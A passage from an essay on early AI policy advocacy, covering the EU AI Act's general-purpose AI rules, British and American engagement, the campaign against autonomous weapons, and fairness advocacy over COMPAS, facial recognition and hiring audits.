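Such a duty was legally possible. In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to make companies report on their largest training projects. Obama could have used it too, although his officials would have found it harder to justify an emergency power when the most famous AI system was one that played Go. A later president could also have cancelled his order as easily as Trump cancelled Biden's. The more lasting benefit might have been having a few officials who knew what to look for when GPT-3 appeared.

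The record favours the first reading for a law that would have stopped a company from building something. Before 2022 no government document discussed here came close to accepting such a law, and the experts on whom officials relied would have opposed it. Advocates could have tried to change those experts' minds first, which was roughly the purpose of the 2015 letter and the technical papers.

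## What early engagement achieved where it was tried

Some people in the AI safety community tried to influence governments in Brussels, London and Washington before ChatGPT. Their best-documented result is a set of legal duties in the European Union for companies that develop general-purpose AI. Safety groups argued in 2021 that such rules were needed, but lawmakers agreed on them only in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the subject famous.

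### The gap in Europe's draft law

In April 2021 the European Commission, which drafts the European Union's laws, proposed the AI Act. The proposal sorted AI systems by use, so a system for screening job applicants could face strict requirements, while a spam filter would not. The category depended on a system's "intended purpose", which was a problem for models with no particular purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023) point out in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* that GPT-3, released ten months before the draft, was such a model. But the Commission had chosen its approach in a white paper in February 2020 and kept to it. Boine and Rolnick think officials had come to picture AI as statistical software, partly because of scandals over programs such as COMPAS, which American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend.

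Two groups noticed the gap during that summer's public consultation. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021) is dated 4 August. Risto Uuk, who now heads the institute's European policy work, recalls that the institute warned that the draft had no way to handle models that cut across its risk categories (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

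Six days later, researchers from Cambridge and Valencia published *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). They urged the Commission to work out how to handle general-purpose models in high-risk settings straight away, while these models' market share was still small. They also wanted a European database of AI safety incidents and a power to add new kinds of high-risk system outside the draft's eight areas. The group had already commented on the white paper and spoken at an assembly on AI in 2020. Those contacts had not prevented the gap, though the researchers may not have raised general-purpose systems at that stage.

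The first official response made matters worse from their point of view. On 29 November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of member states, published a compromise text with a new article exempting general-purpose systems, as Sidley's *EU Council Publishes Changes to Artificial Intelligence Act Proposal* reported. A company could sell a general-purpose model without falling under the Act, and the duties would apply to whoever put the model to a high-risk use.

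Even people worried about advanced AI disagreed about whether the exemption was bad. In the forum discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, one participant leaned towards supporting it, because having no regulation seemed better than having rules designed for a different kind of system. Another thought it would let companies avoid checks on the systems that most needed them, but saw some value in a separate article to which lawmakers could later add suitable duties.

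The Future of Life Institute (FLI) took the second view and drafted replacement articles in a six-page paper, *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022). FLI took the Council's definition of a general-purpose system almost word for word and reversed the exemption, so that the original developer would have to make the system safe. Its main argument was that small European companies couldn't inspect the American models they were building on. Its examples of harm included anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. The paper never mentions extinction. Alfour would probably call that evasive, but the paper gave officials who had no interest in superintelligence a reason to agree.

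### Lobbyists arrived before ChatGPT

France took over the Council presidency in January 2022 and proposed requirements for general-purpose systems. Member states discussed them on 17 May, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*. Developers would have checked their own compliance, whereas FLI wanted an outside body involved. The Commission had at first seen no need even to define such systems, but now supported including them.

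Technology companies fought the proposal for the rest of the year. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) draws on documents the group obtained through freedom of information requests. In July Google told the Commission that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the Act's requirements would be difficult or impossible for them to meet. Microsoft wrote that the Act needed no section on such systems. In September the American government circulated a paper with similar objections. OpenAI also commented on the draft that month, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Lobbied for Amendments to EU's AI Act* credits the company with keeping its general-purpose systems out of the high-risk category.

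By mid-January 2023 members of the European Parliament had recorded 1,012 meetings with lobbyists about AI. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and Google alone had 28. FLI was not among the ten most frequent visitors, so it had nine recorded meetings at most. (Most members didn't have to report their meetings, so the real numbers were surely higher.)

The companies were succeeding in their effort to avoid strict obligations for general-purpose AI. In December 2022 the Council adopted a position that left the Commission to work out the duties later, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*. Corporate Europe Observatory expected the Commission's work to take at least a year and a half. Parliament's negotiators had also set the question aside. In February 2023 Corporate Europe Observatory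 thought strict obligations were "highly unlikely" to come out of the negotiations.

In Brussels, organized opposition began before ChatGPT, once somebody proposed a rule that would have cost the companies a good deal. Lobbyists appeared within months, when few voters had heard of general-purpose AI, much as Culpepper's account of quiet politics would predict.

### The final text and who deserves credit

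The forecast of February 2023 soon looked wrong. In June the European Parliament adopted its own duties for developers of general-purpose models. That autumn France, which had proposed binding requirements the year before, joined Germany and Italy in arguing for a voluntary code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute (2023) compared the competing texts and found the three countries' proposal the weakest, with fewer safeguards than even the new American executive order. Negotiators reached a deal on 8 December after a 36-hour session, and Parliament approved the Act the following March by 523 votes to 46 (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024, *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*).

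FLI got part of what it had requested in 2022. The strictest duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones, which might, for example, help someone carry out a large cyberattack.

| FLI's request in May 2022 | Final law |
|---|---|
| Meet standards of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Cybersecurity protections, for models with systemic risk |
| Assess foreseeable misuse and watch for new risks | Model evaluations, adversarial testing and reports of serious incidents, for models with systemic risk |
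| Give users and other companies safety information | Technical documentation and information for companies that build on the model, with an exemption for most open-source models |
| Pass an assessment by an outside body before release | No equivalent |

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them under the Act until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a model off the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers can meet the requirements. Uuk reports that most large developers have signed it, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces these rules, has more than 125 staff.

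It is hard to say how much of this FLI caused. Uuk helped shape the provisions, so he knows the history well but has an interest in how people remember it. He argues that ChatGPT made a known problem impossible to ignore. The Council was arguing about general-purpose AI a year before ChatGPT, which fits his account. In 2023 FLI also recommended a single category of general-purpose AI that would include "foundation models" and generative systems, and Gstrein and colleagues note that the final text no longer treats these as separate categories.

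But others were involved too. FLI cited ALLAI, another responsible-AI group, for its argument about small businesses. The Mozilla Foundation's *How the EU can take on general purpose AI* dealt with the same question during the negotiations, and the AI Now Institute pressed for broad coverage in April 2023. Green and left-wing members of Parliament had filed amendments that would have treated any system of indeterminate use as high-risk.

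Others give ChatGPT nearly all the credit or blame for the provisions. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognized the gap after ChatGPT's release and then tried to fit "a square peg into a round hole". Gabriele Mazzini, the Commission's main drafter, complains that ChatGPT appeared when the Council was a week from finishing its text. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that he blames the resulting rules on time pressure and "apocalyptic scenarios". The article links that alarm to FLI's 2023 pause letter, so the letter may have done more for the provisions than the articles FLI drafted in 2022.

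Lawmakers would probably have left the matter to the Commission without ChatGPT, as they had already agreed to do. They would probably still have passed something in 2023 without FLI, because they had a definition, several drafts and other groups pressing for action. FLI's early work most likely put the problem on the agenda sooner and made the final text somewhat better. That is a respectable result for one organization, but it had drawbacks. Leicht wrote in Tech Policy Press in December 2024 that the Act had used up a lot of political goodwill and was very unpopular in the countries that matter most for AI.

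### Britain

Researchers at Cambridge raised catastrophic risk with British legislators in 2017, when the House of Lords committee on AI asked for evidence. Simon Beard wrote the submission for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with several colleagues' help. He discussed who would gain from AI, how future systems might cause a catastrophe, and how government might reduce the danger or make it worse. A sister centre at Cambridge also sent evidence. The committee nonetheless set superintelligence aside, so the submission failed on the subject that most concerned the centre.

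Three years after the committee reported, ministers wrote in their national AI strategy that they took the long-term risk of AGI seriously. In the meantime, FHI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience had been in plenty of contact with government. That contact might have led to the sentence about AGI, but private briefings leave few documents to confirm it, and an official who had tried GPT-3 could have reached the same conclusion unaided.

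In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the government announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models, which it turned into the AI Safety Institute by November. The prime minister's meetings with safety advocates that spring probably mattered more than anything written at Cambridge in 2017.

The earlier contacts may still have helped, because officials knew whom to call and could build on the commitments in the 2021 strategy. But the United States announced a safety institute the same week without any such commitments. A country could therefore get an institute without years of quiet preparation, though Britain's had far more money.

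### Matheny and the chip controls

In the United States, the community's most successful early engagement came largely through the career of Jason Matheny, the former FHI researcher who co-led the 2016 federal plan for AI research. He also ran the American intelligence services' research agency and joined a White House committee on AI set up in 2018, according to *Jason Matheny*, published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In 2019 he founded CSET at Georgetown University with $55 million from Open Philanthropy. Congress also appointed him to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and in 2021 he went to the White House, where he held three posts in technology and national security.

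Having a sympathetic person involved did not make everyone else on the commission cautious. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was its chair, and its 15 members included people from Microsoft, Google and Amazon. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the commission called for vastly more spending on AI research, and a leaked commission document warned that China saw AI as a way to take the technological lead. Flynn had feared this kind of race in 2017.

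The policy people most often connect with Matheny's circle is the set of export controls the Biden administration announced on 7 October 2022. They stopped American companies such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China, as CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* explains. They also restricted China's ability to build supercomputers and make its own advanced chips. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift* calls them the most expansive export controls in decades.

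In 2022 CSET researchers reported that the Chinese military relied on American technology and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea for its AI chips, and one of them, Emily Weinstein, proposed a new export control regime to a congressional commission. Matheny had led White House policy on technology and national security while the administration was presumably preparing the rule. But he left for RAND that July, according to the U.S. Congress's *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023), three months before the announcement.

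This makes influence plausible but doesn't prove it. Officials read work from many think tanks, and the administration had its own military reasons to slow China down. CSET may have helped mostly by making the controls practical, through the kind of supply-chain research that Muehlhauser had found so informative.

It's also unclear whether the controls count as a success for AI safety. They limited what American companies could sell to China but not what those companies could build at home. Slower progress in China might make it easier for American developers to pause, or the controls might have convinced both governments that they were in a race. Muehlhauser's respondents couldn't agree on whether faster AI progress was good or bad, so they would have had trouble deciding whether to support the controls.

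### Washington without Matheny's experience

Most people who went to Washington had nothing like Matheny's record. One of the first from the community to go, who arrived in 2018, later wrote that they had done badly because they were socially inept, and that many of the others were too. This person advised anyone considering a move to visit first and let people there judge their personality.

They also thought newcomers easily misread Congress. The members with the least power are the easiest to meet, and their staff are good at making every visitor feel heard. Much of the bargaining takes place in committees, whose chairs can stop a bill from reaching a vote. A newcomer could therefore hold dozens of friendly meetings without changing anything.

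An advocate who met congressional staff in 2023 was better received. Many staffers wanted to learn about AI, and many asked for draft legislation. The advocate concluded that the Overton window in Washington was extremely wide. The veteran of 2018 doubted this, partly because the American military wanted AI for its own purposes. These are two people's impressions, but both suggest that enthusiasm was not enough without knowing who could advance a bill and having one ready.

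### Which requests worked, and whether more were possible

The requests that got furthest fitted into something a government was already doing. FLI proposed articles for a bill that lawmakers were already amending, and Matheny took jobs that someone would have filled anyway. Britain's institute needed money and staff but no new law. The Lords committee had no decision to make about superintelligence, so it could read the Cambridge evidence without acting on it. Requests that would have restrained companies did worse even in Europe, where FLI never got the outside assessment before release that it had asked for.

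More work like FLI's would have been feasible. Six academics with other jobs wrote the joint submission of 2021, and FLI's draft articles fitted into six pages. Following the bill for more than two years afterwards was harder, because it takes somebody's full attention. With about 100 people working on AI governance worldwide in 2022, the community could probably have spared a few more for Brussels. But there were few other bills to work on, since no other large jurisdiction was writing such a broad AI law.

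People like Matheny were much scarcer. He had spent years in government before he founded CSET, and a grant made in 2018 could not have produced ten more people with his experience by 2020. Attitudes in the community didn't help either. The former FHI researcher who defended Ord's decision to write *The Precipice* credits the book with introducing people at the United Nations to AI risk, but guesses that most LessWrong readers in 2019 would have considered Ord's contact with the UN a waste of time.

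The clearest missed opportunity was probably in Brussels before April 2021. The Commission convened 52 experts in 2018 to advise it on AI, nearly half of them from business, and chose the structure of the law over the next two years. It built the law around intended purposes, so general-purpose models were bound to fit badly. A few more people there might have persuaded it to leave room for these models, at a time when hardly any company would have objected. But they would have had only ten months after GPT-3 came out in June 2020. Before then, they would have been asking officials to plan for a kind of system that barely existed.

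## The campaign against autonomous weapons as a test of early advocacy

Activists did campaign early and openly against one use of AI, in weapons that choose and attack targets without human intervention. They began in 2013, nearly ten years before ChatGPT, and soon had many leading AI researchers and most of the public on their side. There is still no binding treaty, although in November 2026 governments agreed to start developing rules, leaving open whether those would be binding.

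### Letters, a film and a pledge

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups, launched in London in April 2013. The campaigners wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before armies came to depend on them. They talked mostly about civilian deaths and whether a machine should ever decide to kill a person, so the campaign was not originally an AI safety project.

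The AI safety community joined the campaign mainly through the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In July 2015 AI and robotics researchers announced an open letter at a large AI conference, and FLI hosted it and verified the signatures. The text, now online as FLI's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The researchers expected such weapons to be feasible "within years, not decades". Because the weapons needed no rare materials, the researchers feared that terrorists and dictators would soon be able to buy them. They also worried that the public would turn against AI in general. The letter has 34,378 signatures. It demanded much more of governments than FLI's letter on AI research had six months earlier.

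FLI's short film *Slaughterbots* followed in November 2017. In it, a salesman unveils palm-sized drones that recognize a face and fire an explosive charge into the victim's head. Unknown attackers then use them to murder politicians and students. In July 2018 FLI published a pledge, signed by DeepMind among others, not to help develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons.

Some people who worried about AI complained that the film distracted viewers from the danger of AI that improves itself without limit. *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* mentions this complaint and concludes that drone swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

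FLI's Anthony Aguirre replied to such doubts in an essay (Aguirre, 2020, *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*). He saw regulating these weapons as practice for governing AGI, since both involve races between rivals, secrecy, national governments and machines whose behaviour is hard to predict. He also thought it was the easiest case to start with, because the public disliked the weapons, the vast majority of AI researchers opposed an arms race, and few if any manufacturers were making money from products that a treaty would prohibit.

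Aguirre also considered the weapons dangerous in themselves. If an armed microdrone costs $100, half of them fail and delivery doubles the cost, each death costs $400, and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million, far less than a nuclear weapons programme. One reader objected that drones that cheap can fly only about 100 metres, that people would go indoors, and that nobody seemed to have built such a weapon in the three years since the film.

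The 2015 letter has proved more accurate than the film, whose swarms of tiny killer drones have not appeared. Common Dreams cites a United Nations report on the Libyan civil war suggesting that autonomous weapons may have killed people for the first time in 2020. By 2026 activists were describing drones that had struck targets independently in a few conflicts, though no army had deployed them widely.

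### What the public thought

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned polls on autonomous weapons. In one, which Ipsos ran in 26 countries, 61% of people opposed the use of these weapons and 22% supported it. Aguirre cites these figures but accidentally swaps them. He also cites a later European poll in which 73% supported an international treaty to prohibit the weapons.

A campaign that pays for a poll has an interest in the result, and Aguirre warned that public understanding of the issue was probably fairly low. He pointed to research suggesting that people easily change their minds once they consider other factors. Telling a pollster that you dislike autonomous weapons also requires no commitment, and few voters anywhere were choosing a government on this issue.

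### Thirteen years in Geneva

Campaigners took their case to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal group of government experts. The first meeting took place about a year after the campaign's launch. Nobody secured similar talks on advanced AI before 2023.

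But the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block even a popular proposal. If each of the 128 members independently had a 1% chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be only about 28%. In this case, several military powers were almost certain to object.

The talks produced little for several years. By 2018, 26 countries, including China, had said they would support some sort of ban, according to the Future of Life Institute's *ICRAC Open Letter Opposes Google's Involvement With Military*. China objected only to using the weapons, not to developing them. In 2019 the members adopted eleven nonbinding guiding principles. These confirmed that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons and that people remain responsible for their use, but they did not prohibit anything.

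At the convention's five-yearly review conference in December 2021, supporters of a treaty tried to get a mandate to negotiate one. Russia, the United States and a few others would not accept the mandate, and the members agreed only to keep talking.

Supporters then turned to the UN General Assembly, where resolutions need only a majority but aren't binding. It voted 152 to 4 in December 2023 for a resolution that stressed the urgency of the problem, and 166 to 3 for another a year later. In November 2025, 156 states supported a third resolution at the committee stage (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The United States, which had voted for the first two, voted against it.

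In 2023, meanwhile, the members gave the Geneva experts the more specific task of formulating, "by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding in advance what kind of instrument it would be (United Nations, 2025). The experts worked on the text for three years. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, and by August 2026 Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair reported that it adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. Campaigners criticized leading countries for stalling (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

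The next review conference ended on 21 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing without human control. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. The result could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this (Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

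A diplomat from a country that supports new laws called the outcome "disappointing but could have been much worse", according to The News International's *'Killer robots'* (2026). FLI's Max Tegmark complained that states had agreed only to talk "for the 14th year". The decision goes further than the 2023 mandate, because the experts are now supposed to develop an accord rather than collect elements for one. But the same countries can still block an accord in 2028.

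### Why popularity didn't produce a treaty

This history counts against the view that early advocacy on advanced AI would have been easy. The campaigners had most of the advantages that the AI safety community supposedly gave up by waiting. They started early, had a simple message and famous supporters, and faced hardly any commercial lobbying. Their opponents didn't need to found a lobby group or spend $100 million, because a delegate could block the campaign's proposals just by objecting.

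Solovyeva and Hynek (2023), in *When stigmatization does not work*, put some of the blame on the campaign itself. They accuse it of "over-securitization", which roughly means insisting too hard that something is a grave security threat. *Slaughterbots* is an obvious target for this criticism, but a gentler film probably wouldn't have persuaded Russia to give up a weapon it wanted.

The weapons' usefulness is probably a better explanation. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, researchers who want limits on autonomous weapons, told a machine-learning conference in 2024 that a ban was no longer realistic because the weapons were already too common and too useful. They observed that governments tend to ban weapons that are both inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. If they are right, a ban had its best chance before armies had tried the weapons,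 which supports the general argument for starting early, although these campaigners did start early and still failed to get a ban.

Campaigners against autonomous weapons might have done better outside Geneva. In the 1990s, campaigners against landmines also failed to get a full ban there, so sympathetic governments negotiated one separately and signed it in Ottawa in 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would have left out the countries most likely to build them, but it would have bound its members and might have embarrassed other countries. There is no binding rule partly because the campaigners stayed in a forum where a few opponents had a veto.

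### What the campaign did build

Still, the coalition has grown. In 2018, 26 countries favoured some sort of ban, and in 2026 around 100 favoured binding rules. These figures measure different commitments, and a country with no plans to build such weapons gives up little by supporting a treaty. The rise from 42 to more than 70 states in under a year is better evidence of growth, because all of them endorsed the same draft as a basis for negotiation.

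A campaign that started after ChatGPT would probably have found plenty of interest, since the war in Ukraine had drawn attention to drones, but it would have been less likely to have a text. The experts needed three years to write theirs, even after diplomats had spent nearly a decade learning the subject in meetings. This preparation is much like Kingdon's "softening up", and if governments suddenly want a treaty after an atrocity, they will have a text to work from.

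There are also signs of a norm among people who build AI. In 2018 academics boycotted KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work on autonomous weapons, and Google gave up a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage after its employees protested. In February 2026 Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War. In the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War's ultimatum* (2026), Tegmark praised Anthropic, OpenAI and leading researchers for insisting that AI should never kill people "without meaningful human control", a phrase almost identical to one in the 2015 letter.

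It's difficult to say how much of this the campaign caused. A company might refuse because it doesn't trust its own models to pick targets. Tegmark wanted lawmakers to enact the principle because he thought nobody's safety should depend on a company's internal policy. And the department, which was the customer, had not accepted the norm, since it issued the ultimatum.

### Did it cost FLI the ear of the Pentagon?

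People who favoured restraint worried that this campaign would antagonize the American military and so reduce its backers' influence on other matters. Aguirre called this argument "terribly misguided". He thought limits on autonomous weapons would make the United States safer, and that military planners were overlooking this because they heard too little from experts on AI. He also pointed out that the government and the armed forces contain many people with different interests, so offending one office wouldn't necessarily mean losing influence with the others.

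He also thought the American position was self-defeating. By his account, American policy largely ruled out fully autonomous lethal weapons for the United States, while American diplomats argued against a treaty that would have imposed the same limit on everyone else.

Aguirre was defending his own organization's work, but defence experts do seem to have objected to the proposal itself rather than to the people making it. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, on which Jason Matheny served, advised against a global ban. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, publicly disputed the scenario in *Slaughterbots* soon after its release, partly because he expected governments to develop defences. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he called a total ban unrealistic given what militaries want, but favoured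 other measures to limit the danger.

The Future of Life Institute's (FLI's) own position probably helped. It accepts many military uses of AI, including missile defence and decision-support tools, but objects to systems that kill without meaningful human control. An officer could disagree with that objection without thinking FLI hostile to the armed forces. The campaign may still have done some damage that went unnoticed, because officials rarely say when they have stopped inviting someone.

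The damage is easier to see inside the AI safety community. Some of Aguirre's readers said they trusted FLI less because of its viral videos and strong rhetoric, and wanted to see a workable proposal before any campaign. One feared that a pointless and costly rule on military AI would turn AI companies against later rules that mattered more. Aguirre doubted that governments had a fixed supply of goodwill towards treaties, and thought each agreement made the next one easier. Officials in Brussels were willing to hear from FLI about general-purpose AI a year later, but they had no weapons to protect, because the AI Act doesn't cover military systems.

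### How advanced AI differs

The governments that would have had to accept a limit on autonomous weapons were also the buyers, and each would have had to trust its rivals to accept the limit too. Before 2022, private companies were doing most of the work on advanced AI, so a government could have restrained them without giving up any of its own weapons. That made the politics easier than for autonomous weapons in one respect, though the companies would have lobbied much harder than any drone maker did in 2015. This difference has shrunk as governments have come to see advanced AI as a source of military power.

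The campaigners got an audience almost at once by working through an existing treaty, but its rules let any member block them. Advocates of AI safety had no such forum, but they could have worked on national laws or on the European Union's, which pass by majority vote. The AI Act passed the European Parliament despite 46 votes against it, any one of which would have been enough to block it under the treaty's rules. The campaign's failure is therefore poor evidence about whether advocates could have won a reporting duty in a single country in 2018. It is much better evidence about the prospects for a global limit on superintelligence, which would need the consent of some of the same powers that blocked a weapons treaty.

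Killer robots are easy to picture, but diplomats still spent years arguing about what counts as one. Some missile defences already fire automatically, and few people want to ban them. A rule that requires a human in the loop might achieve little if the human routinely approves whatever the system proposes. Advocates of a limit on advanced AI in 2016 would have had a harder job, because they would have had to define something that nobody had built and make people fear it.

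## Fairness and AI ethics advocates in the early policy debate

Campaigners against bias and surveillance had an easier target than a future superintelligence, because courts, police forces and employers were already using the systems they objected to. Between 2016 and 2022 these fairness advocates, who included academics, journalists and civil rights lawyers, won local bans on facial recognition and a law on hiring software. Their field, usually called AI ethics, had little contact with the AI safety community. Some people think its head start made later warnings about extinction look like a distraction, while others think its early wins proved that governments could regulate AI, which helped everyone who came after.

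### Risk scores and face classifiers

*Machine Bias* (2016), by the investigative newsroom ProPublica, gave the field its most famous example. It examined COMPAS, a program that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to commit another crime. COMPAS gave one defendant, Brisha Borden, an 8 after she and a friend took a child's bike and scooter that were sitting outside, but she did not reoffend.

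The reporters also obtained two years of scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request and matched them to later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45% of black people had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white people. Among those who were arrested again, 48% of white people had a low score, compared with 28% of black people.

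Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp disputed ProPublica's conclusion in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, calling its statistics faulty. By another standard, COMPAS treated black and white defendants similarly, since 63% of the black defendants with medium or high scores were arrested again, as were 59% of the white defendants with such scores.

Both sides' figures can be right, because the two groups had different arrest rates. For example, a tool might catch 60% of future reoffenders in every group and be right about 60% of the people it flags. In a group of 100 where 50 will reoffend, it flags 50 people and is wrong about 20, which is 40% of those who won't reoffend. In a group of 100 where 40 will reoffend, it flags 40 and is wrong about 16, or 27% of those who won't. Whether that is unfair depends on which error a person cares about. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's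 COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a mistake that had inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but it hardly changed the error rates that had made the news.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three commercial facial analysis programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. In two standard collections of test photographs, 79.6% and 86.2% of the people were lighter-skinned, so a developer who relied on them could easily have missed the problem. Joy Buolamwini began the project as a master's thesis after face detection systems struggled with her own face, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*.

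The study gave campaigners a number that any council member could understand. It tested how well software guesses gender, which is a different task from identifying a suspect, so it didn't measure how often police software picks the wrong person.

### City bans, a hiring law and the White House

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban facial recognition by its police and other departments. Mehrotra (2019), in *San Francisco Bans Facial-Recognition Tools for Its Police and Other City Departments*, traces the ordinance back to 2014, when a licence-plate reader mistook Denise Green's Lexus for a stolen car. Six officers forced her onto her knees at gunpoint, and the city spent about $500,000 settling the lawsuits. A lawyer from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) helped draft the ordinance, 25 privacy, civil rights and justice groups supported it, and few people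 in the city opposed it. One objector, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, the think tank that had mocked Hawking and Musk as Luddites, wanted safeguards instead of a ban.

The ban also caused little disruption. San Francisco's police weren't using facial recognition at the time, as MIT Technology Review pointed out, and private companies could keep using it. Within three years, at least 16 more municipalities had passed bans, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

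The movement then lost ground. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition moratoriums, bans and un-bans wash across the United States* reports that Virginia replaced its ban on local police use with guidelines that allow much of it. The Washington Post found that San Francisco's police had got other agencies to attempt at least five face matches for them, according to Biometric Update's *Police in US cities that ban facial recognition*. A 2024 ballot measure then expanded police powers, and 48 Hills' *What happened to SF's privacy culture?* (2026) describes the original ban as more or less dead. But local campaigns can still win. De Young's *Tempe becomes first in Arizona to ban all Flock-like cameras* (2026) reports a ban on automated licence-plate readers, the kind of device that misread Green's car.

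New York City's law on hiring software has had a similar history. The city enacted it in December 2021, and the rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) from the DCWP, the city department that enforces the law. Employers that use the software to help decide whom to hire or promote must get it audited for bias within the year before they use it, and must notify candidates. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls this the world's first law of its kind, but found that only 18 of 391 employers had posted audits and 13 had posted notices. Some of the rest may not have used software that the law covers. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. In December 2025 the state comptroller called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased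 risk for employers* (2026).

The federal government went no further than principles. In October 2022, weeks before ChatGPT's release, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which set out five principles, including protection from algorithmic discrimination. The blueprint was not binding, but Baum and colleagues (2023) thought it prepared the way for federal regulation.

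### Why lawmakers listened

Fairness advocates could point to people who had already suffered. Green could sue, and the city had to explain itself. Successful bans often followed lawsuits, investigative reporting or a tragedy, according to Vice's *Facial recognition is racist. Why aren't more cities banning it?*

Fairness advocates also didn't need a new kind of law. American law already recognized "disparate impact", in which an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a disadvantage. New York's audits apply that idea to software. If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 21 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, and the employer has a gap to explain. Illinois amended its existing Human Rights Act to cover AI in employment from January 2026 (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Groups such as the ACLU already had lawyers, members and contacts on city councils.

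People worried about superintelligence had no victim to point to, no suitable statute and no comparable set of allies. But San Francisco's facial recognition ban should interest those who regret the safety community's restraint, because the city outlawed a technology its police had not yet adopted. A related mistake by an older machine was enough to win support for the ban. After an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a safety group might similarly have asked for mandatory reporting of serious AI accidents. It would have been much harder to use a car crash to argue for limits on superintelligence.

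### The distraction criticism

Fairness researchers criticized talk of AI doomsday years before ChatGPT was released. In 2016, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in Nature that fears about the distant future were drawing attention away from systems already in use.

The complaint became much louder after the pause letter of March 2023, which cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the costs and biases of large language models. The paper's four listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. In the *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they wrote that the harms of "so-called AI" were "real and present" and resulted from the acts of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative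 labour.

PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quotes more of the statement. The four listed several harms: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They associated the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with longtermism and criticized the letter for "fearmongering and AI hype". They also rejected the idea that society must adapt to whatever the companies build, arguing that the race towards bigger models was "not a preordained path". Mitchell told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." FLI's Max Tegmark answered that people should take both short-term and long-term risks seriously.

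Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton objected more narrowly that the letter offered no remedy for misinformation, unpaid use of artists' work or security flaws, according to Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023).

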